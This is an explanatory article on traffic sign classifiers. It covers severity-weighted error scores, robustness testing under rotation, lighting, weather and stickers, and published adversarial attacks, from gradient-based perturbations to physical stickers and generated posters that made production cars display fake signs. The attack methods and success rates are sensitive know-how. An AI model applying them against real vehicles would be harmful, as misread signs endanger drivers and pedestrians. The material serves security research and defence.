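The 2025 study also tested the networks on pictures altered to cause mistakes. The stronger of its two attacks alters each picture in ten small steps, each chosen to push the classifier towards a mistake. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, this attack reduced accuracy to 56.77% for VGG16 and 55.47% for EfficientNetB0. VGG16 was slightly more accurate, but it made 195 severe mistakes to EfficientNetB0's 118, and its safety score was lower, at 64.52% compared with 70.23%. With a budget of 0.05, the two accuracies were almost equal, at 51.29% and 51.12%, but VGG16 made 310 severe mistakes and EfficientNetB0 made 169.

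These gaps are much better evidence than a gap of two pictures, although errors on pictures of the same sign are probably still correlated. They don't show that EfficientNetB0 is the safer design in general. On ArTS, a second collection with 24 classes of sign, the more accurate model again made more of the severe mistakes, but this time it was EfficientNetB0. Under the attack with a budget of 0.03, it was 92.14% accurate and made 40 severe mistakes, while VGG16 was 90.24% accurate and made 26.

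The voting method affected the number of severe mistakes much more than it affected accuracy. At 0.03 on GTSRB, the majority vote scored 61.74% with 338 severe mistakes, and the soft vote with risk weights scored 62.20% with 48. Part of the reason is probably that the majority system used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed, and AlexNet alone made 539 severe mistakes under this attack. This choice of tie-breaker has little effect on accuracy, which counts every wrong answer the same, whichever network it comes from.

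Voting may help less than it appears to. The researchers do not say which network they used to create the attacked pictures for the voting test. AlexNet's results in that test are identical to its results when attacked alone, which suggests that it was the target. If so, the other two networks were tested on pictures designed to fool AlexNet, and an attacker who targeted the combined system would probably cause more errors. Even in this test, the best voting systems misread more than a third of the signs.

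### Who decides how severe a mistake is

The severity levels are judgements, and the full matrix that Gao and colleagues published contains some doubtful ones.

- Reading "stop" as the general danger sign is level 0, and so is reading it as "go straight".
- Reading "give way" as "priority road" is also level 0, although the two signs tell a driver opposite things about who goes first. Reading "stop" as "priority road" is level 1.
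- Confusing "go left" with "go right" is level 2, but confusing "keep left" with "keep right" is only level 1, although a car that passes an island on the wrong side may meet oncoming traffic.
- Reading a limit of 120 as 60 is level 2, the same as reading 60 as 120. Sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous, but it is not obvious that it's as dangerous as driving at twice the limit.

Some entries do depend on direction. Reading 30 as 50 is level 2, and reading 50 as 30 is level 1.

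Doubtful entries are a poor reason to go back to plain accuracy, which amounts to giving every mistake the same severity. Anyone can dispute the entries in an explicit matrix, and anyone with the confusion matrices can recalculate the scores with different entries. It would help to base the severity levels on something other than the researchers' own opinion. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) suggest a basis for classifying the objects a car meets on the road. They listed what the German traffic code requires a driver to do about each kind of object, and merged the kinds that carry identical duties. Where an object could go in several places in their hierarchy, they compared the official penalties for ignoring the duties involved. They did not extend the hierarchy to individual traffic signs, but the same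 method could work there. Signs that demand the same behaviour would share a category, and the fine for disobeying a sign would give a rough measure of severity, though fines reflect more than physical danger.

The harm from a misread sign also depends on what the car does with the reading, so a table of signs can't completely determine severity. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, assesses risk by combining severity with how often the situation occurs and whether an average driver could still avoid the harm. If the car only shows a misread speed limit on the dashboard, the driver can ignore it. In a highly automated car there may be nobody able to intervene, so the same mistake gets a worse rating.

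A more direct approach is to measure the manoeuvre that a mistake would cause. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues did this for systems that detect objects around a car. They graded a false detection by how much speed the car would lose, and a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake. Between 65 and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. A similar measure for signs could use the difference between the speed a car adopts and the speed it should adopt.

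### Distance between signs

Some researchers rate a mistake by how different the two classes are, which avoids rating every pair by hand. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) arranges classes in a tree of broader and narrower categories and treats a mistake as worse the further apart the two classes are in the tree. The paper argues that image classifiers now make fewer mistakes, but that the remaining ones are as likely as before to be absurd or catastrophic.

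*Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2019) describes each GTSRB class by five attributes: shape, colour, whether it is crossed out, pictogram and number. A speed limit sign of 60, for example, is round, red and not crossed out, with the pictogram "number" and the number 60. There are 49 possible attribute values, so each class becomes a list of 49 numbers, with a 1 for each of its five values and 0 elsewhere. The semantic distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. When both lists have five 1s, the cosine is the number of attribute values the classes share, divided by five.

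Speed limits of 20 and 120 share everything except the number, so their distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Limits of 20 and 30 are also 0.2 apart, as are two warning triangles with different pictures. "No overtaking" and "end of no overtaking" differ in colour and in being crossed out, so their distance is 0.4. This is nearly useless as a measure of harm, because it gives reading 20 as 120 the same score as confusing two triangles. Sign designers deliberately made all speed limits look alike, so the distance is small where a mistake can be serious. The distance is also the same in both directions, which Mori and colleagues see as a general weakness of distances, because mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child.

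Brunner and colleagues proposed the distance as a way to catch mistakes, not as a measure of harm. They estimated the five attributes from the network's internal values and compared them with those of the class it had chosen. Their network, which was 99.27% accurate, sometimes classified "end of no overtaking" as "no overtaking". For these pictures the estimated attributes were round, red, crossed out and cars, a combination that no sign has. The red probably came from colour fringes caused by the camera lens. In their comparison, the distance detected mistakes nearly as well as a standard method that runs the network 100 times on each picture.

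The average severity of mistakes can mislead on any scale. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes with a severity of 5 each, and a new version makes the same 10 plus another 10 with a severity of 1. The average drops from 5 to 3, although the new version is worse. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found this pattern in two training methods meant to make mistakes milder. At the settings they examined, the methods had mostly added mild mistakes and left the number of severe ones about the same. The risk score that Gao and colleagues use avoids this problem because it averages over all pictures, including those classified correctly, so an extra mistake can never lower it.

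### Choosing the less costly answer

A severity matrix can also change a classifier's output. Under a cost-sensitive rule, the system calculates the expected penalty for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the lowest, which need not be the one with the highest confidence. Suppose a classifier assigns 60% confidence to a limit of 100 and 40% to a limit of 60, and that the penalty is 10 points for reading 60 as 100 and 1 point for the reverse. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for answering "100" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for answering "60", so the system answers "60". It would answer "100" only if its confidence in that limit were above 10/11, or about 91%.

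The rule needs no retraining, but its effect depends on how the penalties are defined. Karthik and colleagues proved that if the penalties are distances in a tree of classes, the rule never changes an answer whose confidence exceeds 50%. Switching to another class adds the distance between the two classes to the penalty if the first answer was right, and reduces the penalty by at most that distance if it was wrong. Because the first answer is right more than half the time, switching raises the average penalty. The rule changed the answer in the speed-limit example because the two penalties were unequal. Modern networks usually give their first choice well over 50% confidence, so a rule with tree-based penalties would seldom change their answers.

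The matrix that Gao and colleagues made for scoring would produce strange decisions if someone used it to choose answers. If a picture certainly shows a speed limit, with a 60% chance that the limit is 60 and a 40% chance that it is 120, answering "60" has an expected penalty of 4 points. Answering "roundabout" has a penalty of only 1, because reading any speed limit as a roundabout sign is level 1. The answer with the lowest expected penalty is therefore one that is certainly wrong. A matrix meant for decisions would need an option to give no answer, with its own penalty.

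The rule also depends on realistic confidences. If a network assigns 99.9% confidence to a wrong answer, multiplying the remaining 0.1% by 10 rarely changes the decision.

The alternative is to account for the harm of each mistake during training. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defined a measure of robustness that counts only harmful changes of class, weighted by how harmful they are, and gave a method for training networks to be robust in this sense. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a version that works for larger networks and images. It adds a penalty whenever a harmful wrong class comes too close to the right one.

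Their results on photographs of skin lesions show that methods with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many dangerous mistakes they make, although they did not test their own method on traffic signs. They treated calling a malignant lesion benign as ten times as bad as the reverse, and compared eight training methods, whose accuracies ranged from 80.5 to 83.2%. One method that ignored the difference in severity was 83.1% accurate but recognised only 0.8% of the malignant lesions, because most lesions in the data were benign and it nearly always answered "benign". The new method was 83.2% accurate and recognised 41.3%, the best result of the eight, though still less than half.

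## Changes that ordinary driving brings to the image

A classifier makes more mistakes, both mild and severe, when the image gets worse. The GTSRB test shows little of this, because the Bochum group filmed only in daylight and every test picture captures its sign at one moment. An engineer can't tell from a correct answer on that picture whether the classifier would still have read the sign with the camera tilted by five degrees or with a sticker on the sign. Researchers can find out by altering the test pictures.

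### How a robustness test works

The tester chooses a kind of change, such as rotation, and a range, such as up to 15 degrees in either direction. A program then searches that range for a version of each picture that the classifier gets wrong. One such version is enough for the picture to count as a failure, however many other versions the classifier reads correctly. The result is

robustness score = correctly classified pictures that stay correct under every tested change / all correctly classified pictures

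The score leaves out pictures that the classifier misclassifies when they are unaltered, so a less accurate classifier is not scored on some of the hardest pictures.

Corruption benchmarks usually alter each picture in a fixed or random way and report average accuracy on the results, which can be very different from the robustness score. Suppose a tester rotates 1,000 pictures to each of the 31 whole-degree angles from −15 to +15, and the classifier misreads every picture at exactly one angle other than zero. Its average accuracy is 30/31, or 96.8%, but its robustness score is 0. If the classifier instead misreads 32 pictures at every angle except zero and makes no other mistakes, both figures are about 97%.

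The average estimates how often a car would misread a sign, provided the changes are as common on the road as in the test. The robustness score doesn't depend on how common the changes are, but it doesn't estimate how often a car would fail. A score of 30% for stickers does not mean that a car would misread 70% of signs with stickers, because most stickers are not in the worst possible place.

The measured score also depends on how thoroughly testers search for failures. Rotation has only one setting, so a program can try it in small steps. A sticker has four settings (horizontal position, vertical position, size and angle), and 20 values of each make 160,000 versions of every picture. Testers can rarely try them all, so they may miss some failures. The true score for the whole range can therefore be lower than the measured one, but it can't be higher, because every failure they find is real.

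### The German case study

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and LatticeFlow, a company in Zurich, applied this method to GTSRB. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to test. One started from Inception-v3, a large network already trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and reached 99.0% test accuracy. The other, a smaller version trained only on traffic signs, reached 97.4%.

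| Change | Score of the 97.4% network | Score of the 99.0% network |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian (random) noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, same over the whole picture | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Rescaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Brightness, varying across the picture | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

The high scores are partly a result of how the networks were trained. During training, the researchers randomly rotated the pictures by up to 15 degrees, cropped them, and slightly changed their brightness, contrast and colours. They suggest that the networks perform best on changes included in their training. Neither network was trained on pictures with stickers or artificially uneven light.

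Uneven light is common on real roads, where a tree can shade half a sign or the metal can reflect the sun. The test for it can brighten some parts of a picture while darkening others. This allows many more variations than changing the whole picture at once, so some increase in failures was expected, but for the better network the share of pictures with a known failure rose from 3.4% to 43.9%.

In the sticker test, the more accurate of the two networks did worse. Accuracy may not be the reason, since the networks also differ in size and in the number of pixels they take in. The scores also depend on how large a sticker the test allows. If a sticker covered the first digit of a speed limit, a person couldn't read the sign either. The exact limits are in a separate technical report, not in the paper.

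Berghoff and colleagues also found that the smaller network's failures on the priority-road sign included groups of pictures with direct sunlight, very low light, an object hiding part of the sign, or a background that resembled it. A developer can use such a list to decide which pictures to add to the training data. Sunlight was a plausible weak point for this sign, because the winning committee in 2011 also had trouble with an overexposed priority-road sign.

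### Two changes at once

On the road, several changes usually happen together. At dusk, for example, a picture is darker, noisier and more likely to be blurred. Berghoff and colleagues therefore tested pairs of changes. Shifting the picture sideways or up and down gave a robustness score of 94.7%, and rescaling it gave 93.0%. When the search could do both, the score was 85.5%.

The combined failure rate could not have been predicted from the separate scores. Shifting alone made 5.3% of the pictures fail, and rescaling alone made 7.0% fail. Together these groups contain at most 12.3% of the pictures, but 14.5% failed when the two changes were combined. At least 2.2% of the pictures therefore failed only when they were both shifted and rescaled.

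Rotation and blur behaved differently. Their separate scores were 96.1 and 96.9%, so up to 7.0% of the pictures failed under one or the other, and 6.5% failed in the combined test. The separate failures could explain all of those. Without running the combined test, nobody could have known which pair would produce new failures. (The paper doesn't make clear which network these figures belong to, and the scores for rescaling and rotation match neither column of the table above, so they are best compared only with each other.)

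Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. The study lists 16 changes to noise, geometry and colour, which form 120 pairs and 560 groups of three, and each change added to a combination adds another setting to search. A tester has to choose the combinations that matter, and to do that they need to know which conditions occur together on real roads.

### Rain, snow and distance

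CURE-TSR is a benchmark for the other approach, which measures average accuracy on corrupted pictures. It has about 2.2 million images of 14 classes of sign, under 12 conditions that include weather, blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) used it to compare ways of preparing a network for snow and rain. They trained a small network on 19,610 clean pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and tested it on 3,334 pictures at each severity level.

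Three of their methods used no examples of the weather in question. One used only clean pictures. Adversarial training added pictures with small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes, and AugMix added random mixtures of standard image edits. The other methods used a generator, a second network that learns to add snow or rain to a clean picture, with settings that control how the weather looks. The researchers chose the settings at random, drew ten and kept the one that the classifier handled worst, or adjusted them in ten steps to maximize the classifier's error. The last two methods search for the worst case during training, as a robustness test does.

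| Training method | Accuracy in snow, level 5 | Accuracy in rain, level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training | below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Generated weather, random | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Generated weather, worst of ten | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Generated weather, ten-step search | 75.8% | 62.8% |

The figures are averages over five training runs, with the generator set to level 5. A milder setting worked better for rain. The ten-step search with level 2 rain reached 70.2% accuracy on level 5 rain, the study's best result on that test, while random level 2 rain reached 66.1%. Even the best network misread about three signs in ten in the heaviest rain and about one in four in the heaviest snow.

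Networks trained with AugMix did much worse in rain than networks with no preparation, so making training pictures more varied can do harm. The researchers left out the part of AugMix that trains a network to give consistent answers to different versions of a picture, so this is not quite a test of the original method. The generated-weather methods had an advantage, because a generator has to learn from examples of the condition. Their results show what a developer can gain by knowing in advance that it will rain, but not how the same network would perform in fog or with dirt.

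Severity greatly affects the results. In level 2 snow, adversarial training scored 96.6% and the best method 97.2%, so a test with only mild snow would have made the choice of method look unimportant. The severity levels are software settings, and the study does not relate them to visibility on a road.

Distance also degrades a picture. Zhao and colleagues selected the test crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels from their worldwide collection of signs in 454 classes. All 19 of their models did worse on these than on the full test set. The best, CLIP, which was first trained on images paired with captions, fell from 95.3 to 93.1%. ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 92.6 to 87.7%. The weakest model fell from 91.6 to 83.3%, so the gap between best and worst grew from under 4 percentage points to almost 10. The full set also includes the small crops, so the difference between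 small and large signs must be greater than these drops.

### Austrian and German pictograms

If image quality matters this much, some sign designs might be easier to recognize in bad conditions than others. The question was a practical one in Austria, where a designer had proposed new pictograms that people could read more easily. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) compared the current Austrian pictograms, the proposed ones and the German ones for 24 prohibition and warning signs.

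No photographs of the proposed signs existed, so the researchers made pictures of them from 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways. They digitally replaced the pictogram in each photograph and added mirrored copies. They then reduced the resolution by varying amounts to imitate distance, and applied one of ten other corruptions, such as rain, blur or noise. Each picture received the same corruption in all three designs, so only the pictogram differed. This produced 756,000 pictures, on which they trained 108 networks of two types. The results below are for the type that had scored 99.66% on GTSRB.

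| Design in training | Design in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | Current Austrian | 98.9% |
| Proposed Austrian | Proposed Austrian | 98.7% |
| German | German | 98.9% |
| Current Austrian | German | 83.9% |
| German | Current Austrian | 82.0% |
| Current Austrian | Proposed Austrian | 80.2% |
| German | Proposed Austrian | 77.4% |
| Proposed Austrian | German | 75.3% |

Networks tested on the sign design they had trained on did almost equally well with all three designs. The differences were not statistically significant, and even at the lowest resolutions accuracy was between 94.5 and 95% for each design. But accuracy fell by about 15 to 23 percentage points when networks were tested on a different design from the one they had trained on, although a driver from one country can read the other country's signs at once. Clearer images did not help, as networks trained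 on the current Austrian signs correctly classified 68% of the proposed ones at the mildest level of corruption and 71% at the harshest.

A few signs caused most of the loss. Networks trained on German signs recognised only 1.1% of the current Austrian signs that ban trucks with trailers, and mostly classified them as the sign that bans all trucks. The German version shows the whole truck, while the current Austrian one shows only a small part of it. Using a method that marks which parts of a picture contribute most to an answer, the researchers found that the networks often relied on a few details. For the Austrian sign that warns of drivers going the wrong way, they relied on the two cars at the bottom instead of the oncoming car, because those two were enough to tell this sign from the other 23. A redesign can remove such a detail and still leave the meaning clear to people.

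The study did find that thicker stripes on the pedestrian crossing sign helped networks recognise it. The current Austrian warning sign shows a zebra crossing with thin stripes that vanish in poor pictures. Networks trained on that design ignored the stripes and mistook 1.9% of pedestrian crossing signs for cyclist crossing signs. Networks trained on the proposed design, which has thicker stripes, used them and made this mistake with 0.3% of the signs. Maletzky and colleagues conclude that human readability should still guide the design of signs, and that developers should retrain their classifiers whenever a design changes. The exact percentages may not be reliable, because all the test pictures come from two of the 14 photographs, one for each shape of sign.

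### Simulated conditions and production systems

One objection to most of these results is that the bad weather was simulated in software. Maletzky and colleagues say they wanted to push the networks to their limits, not to be realistic. They also describe a real effect they left out. Signs have a reflective coating, and in an overexposed picture the bright areas seem to spread over the dark lines beside them, hiding fine details. A network that passed every simulated test could still fail on such pictures.

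A proper check of a simulation would compare photographs of the same signs in real rain and in dry weather with rain added by software, to see whether the classifier fails on the same signs in both sets. None of these studies did that. Sielemann and colleagues came closest with computer-generated German signs, which have physically calculated lighting and dirt and wear produced by a trained network. Their classifier scored high on real GTSRB pictures, which is good evidence that the generated signs resemble ordinary ones. It is weaker evidence that the heavy dirt and extreme light are realistic, because they affect few GTSRB pictures.

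A dataset of real pictures may still not test the condition it shows. GLARE, a collection from 2023, contains road scenes with real sun glare and signs of 41 classes. But *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found that the glare is mostly in the sky and seldom on the sign. A classifier that sees only the cropped sign could therefore do well on GLARE without having to cope with glare. Real differences in light can matter, though. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy when they had to go from dark GTSRB pictures to bright ones.

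Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge that carmakers' classifiers, trained with far more resources, should be more robust on average than the ones they tested. Their results give this some support, because the network trained on more data did better in six of the seven tests in the table. It did not do better in the sticker test, so extra training can't be assumed to help with every change. Outsiders can't check this in manufacturers' systems, which are closed. According to BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the office began work in 2022 on general requirements and tools for auditing such systems, as a first step towards a technical guideline.

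## Signs altered on purpose

Someone who wants a car to misread a sign can search for the change that works best, rather than rely on the effects of weather, dirt or ordinary stickers. Researchers have done this many times with GTSRB classifiers, and a few groups have tried it on production cars, with widely varying results.

### How an attacker chooses a change

During training, a program measures the network's error with a number called the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class low confidence. The program then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It uses the gradient to adjust the weights and lower the loss. An attacker can use the same calculation to raise the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that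 number increased slightly.

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a review of this research, describe the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. It changes every number in the image by the same small amount ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient)

Suppose an image has only three numbers, with gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 2. The method raises the first and third numbers by 2 and lowers the second by 2, so the loss rises by about 2 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 1.6. An image with thousands of numbers adds thousands of terms to that sum, so the loss can rise a lot even if ε is too small for a person to notice the change.

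The estimate is accurate only for small changes, because the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and brings the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign, and changes the image to raise the confidence score for that class.

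Calculating the gradient requires the network's weights, which makes this a white-box attack. Carmakers keep their weights secret, so an attack on a car is normally a black-box attack. The attacker can design the altered sign to fool their own network and hope that it also fools the one in the car. This is called transfer, and it works often enough to be a concern, probably because networks trained on similar pictures rely on similar details.

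The best-established practical defence is adversarial training on attacked pictures, but it mainly protects against the kind of change used in training.

### From image files to printed signs

A change of one or two brightness levels per pixel is easy to make in an image file, but a camera may not detect it on a real sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes other difficulties of a physical attack. The distance and angle change as the car approaches, and the light varies. The attacker can alter the sign but not what is behind it, and a printer reproduces colours imperfectly.

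They solved this by searching for one pattern that works on average across many pictures of the sign. They used photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and artificially varied the cropping and brightness. They confined the pattern to part of the sign's surface, penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and made it look like graffiti. The changes are large and easy to see, but a passer-by would probably take them for vandalism.

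Eykholt and colleagues presented this work at a computer-vision conference in 2018, and it became the standard example of a physical attack. They trained one of their two classifiers on GTSRB, replacing the German stop signs with US ones because they had no German stop sign to test. It was 95.7% accurate. They put stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The classifier labeled it a speed limit of 80, as they had intended, in 12 of the 15 pictures, and labeled it correctly in only two. From straight ahead at 10 feet or more, its confidence in the wrong answer was between 95 and 99%. They also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack succeeded in 87.5% of the frames they sampled.

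These conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers knew the classifier's weights and cropped every picture by hand to match those they had used to design the stickers. With less careful cropping, the share of pictures classified as "80" fell to 60%, although the classifier labelled none of them "stop".

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested altered signs on a production car whose software they could not inspect. They trained two networks on the GTSRB speed limit signs and used them to design about 1,500 altered signs. To avoid printing them all, they showed each sign on a television screen, photographed it from several angles and distances, and ran a different network on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled that network in more than 90% of the views. The researchers chose a smaller set of these by hand, printed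 them at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. The researchers also counted a sign as successful if it made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, but not if the car ignored it. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed two rounds of selection. Before the test, the researchers had expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer. But a patient attacker could select signs in the same way, so the result is still relevant to security.

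Later work has tried to make the changes less conspicuous. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, altered only a thin ring along the sign's edge, which covered less than a tenth of the picture on average. They tested this on Chinese signs with four networks, one of them based on a design for GTSRB. On image files, the highest success rates during training ranged from 80.1 to 92.0% across the networks. They then printed the examples that had transferred best on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone. The prints fooled the GTSRB-type network, which they were designed to fool, in 78.3% of the photographs, and the other three networks in 43.3 to 51.7%. All four networks read the unaltered prints correctly.

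The phone was between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the paper, and the attack succeeded less often as the distance grew. A print 20 cm across looks as large at 1.5 metres as a 60 cm sign does at 4.5 metres, so the test shows little about the distances at which a car has to read signs. Ji and colleagues measured how well the ring blended in by calculating the similarity between images, and left tests with human viewers for future work.

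### Thirty attacks on four production cars

Tests on a single classifier or car can't show how widespread a weakness is. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, reports the first larger comparison. It tested four borrowed or rented car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. It does not say which results belong to which model. One car could recognise only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which made five functions to test.

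Wang and colleagues chose attacks that hide a sign, so that the car does not detect it. They designed signs with three published methods, RP2 (from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE, using each method against two detection networks that stood in for the unknown software in the cars. Three methods, two networks and five functions gave 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times, at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

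The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run. They also displayed the altered signs on every run in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, the attack worked on all three runs, so its overall success rate was 6 runs in 90, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks other than the one used to design the attack.

Both successes were against stop sign recognition in the car that could read both kinds of sign. One used RP2, which had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers, at 18.9%. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and the paper that introduced it also reported fooling a commercial car, but FTE worked on none of these four cars. An attack's success against academic networks was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would work on a car.

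Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods because none of the inventors had published their code. Poor copies are not a very likely cause of the failures. Against the networks used in the original white-box tests, the copies succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8% in the original papers.

The average of 6.67% is less informative than the individual results. It depends on which cars and attacks were tested, and it describes none of the five functions well. Four of them withstood every attack, and the fifth failed completely against two of the six signs used on it. Each combination also had only three runs. By the formula behind the rule of three, an attack that fails three times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 63%. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in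 2023. This figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks did so badly partly because many cars keep a sign and its position in memory until they have passed it, a behavior the researchers call spatial memorization. They parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. They displayed a speed limit as they passed the spot, and kept a stop sign on the display until then. Ordinary object tracking would have dropped the hidden sign within about three seconds.

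To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. Suppose the car checks 10 frames and an attack fools each one independently with probability p. Then

chance of hiding a sign = p¹⁰

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

An attack that fools a classifier in 90% of frames can be less of a threat than one that fools it in 10%. If hiding a sign requires fooling all ten frames in a sequence, and the frames are independent, an attack with a 90% chance per frame succeeds 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. If faking a sign requires fooling only one of the ten, an attack with a 10% chance per frame succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time.

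Real frames are not independent. Consecutive frames show nearly the same picture, so an attack that fools one will usually fool the next. If all 10 frames always had the same outcome, memory would have no effect, and hiding would succeed 90% of the time and faking 10%. Real frames fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so the formulas tend to exaggerate the effect of memory.

The probability of hiding a sign also changes with distance, which makes hiding it harder than the average suggests. Wang and colleagues printed altered stop signs and tested them outdoors against the networks they were designed to fool, in five-metre stretches starting 30 metres away.

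| Hiding method | Frames fooled, average | Frames fooled, worst stretch | Whole approach (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 succeeded in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only one in ten between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with a memory would normally detect the sign. The formula behind the last column, like the one above, multiplies the success rates along the approach as if they were independent. It averages over several driving speeds and over cars that need up to a second to store a sign. A car crosses two or three stretches in a second, so FTE's result can be higher than its success rate on its worst stretch.

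Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failed attacks, because the one car without a memory withstood all six stop sign attacks and the car that failed had one. The software in most of the cars may have been too different from the stand-in networks. The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour in the tests. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. A car with a memory therefore had about six times as long to get one clear view as it would at 30, so hiding a sign may be easier at normal speeds than in these tests.

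### Faking a sign

If memory protects cars against hidden signs, it should make them more vulnerable to fake ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the study of four cars, tested attacks with fake signs. The researchers steered a text-to-image generator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, towards pictures that a detection network detects as a particular sign but that look to people like a logo, graffiti or a cartoon animal. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

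The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. On average, the attack fooled the network in 83.3% of the frames. Fake stop signs worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, while fake 5 km/h limit signs worked in more than 96% of frames in any light.

The researchers then drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, and moved the car away after every run to clear its memory. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist. This result qualifies the 6.67% by showing that commercial systems are not generally resistant to altered images. But the two studies used different methods, signs and sets of cars, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to memory alone. Ma and colleagues recorded only what the cars displayed,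 not whether they braked. In a simulator, a car stopped for their fake stop sign in all 10 trials and never for the three older fakes they compared it with.

Of 121 people who looked at the pictures, 21% thought the fake contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The attack depends on networks recognising a stop sign where most people do not. When the researchers left the word "STOP" out of the description, only 19% of viewers recognised a stop sign, but the network still did so in 82% of cases.

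Existing defences either let most attacks through or stopped the network from detecting most genuine signs. One filter, NutNet, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the network then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

### How much danger the attacks imply

An attack's success rate on a GTSRB classifier alone overstates the danger to a car. In such a test, the attacker usually knows the classifier's weights, the image is already cropped to the sign, and a single wrong answer counts as a success. A car has to find the sign first and then sees it many times. Someone who wants to cause a crash could instead take down a stop sign, which would mislead human drivers as well. The results from the four cars support this lower estimate of the danger for hidden signs.

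Wang and colleagues did not test the attacks that GTSRB researchers mostly study, which turn one sign into another. They point out that the effect of a car's memory on such attacks would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one. The closest evidence is a test by Morgulis and colleagues, in which carefully selected signs fooled a car. One also cannot count on a map to correct a misreading, because 12 of the 13 brands that Wang and colleagues found to offer sign recognition mention only the camera in their manuals and on their websites.

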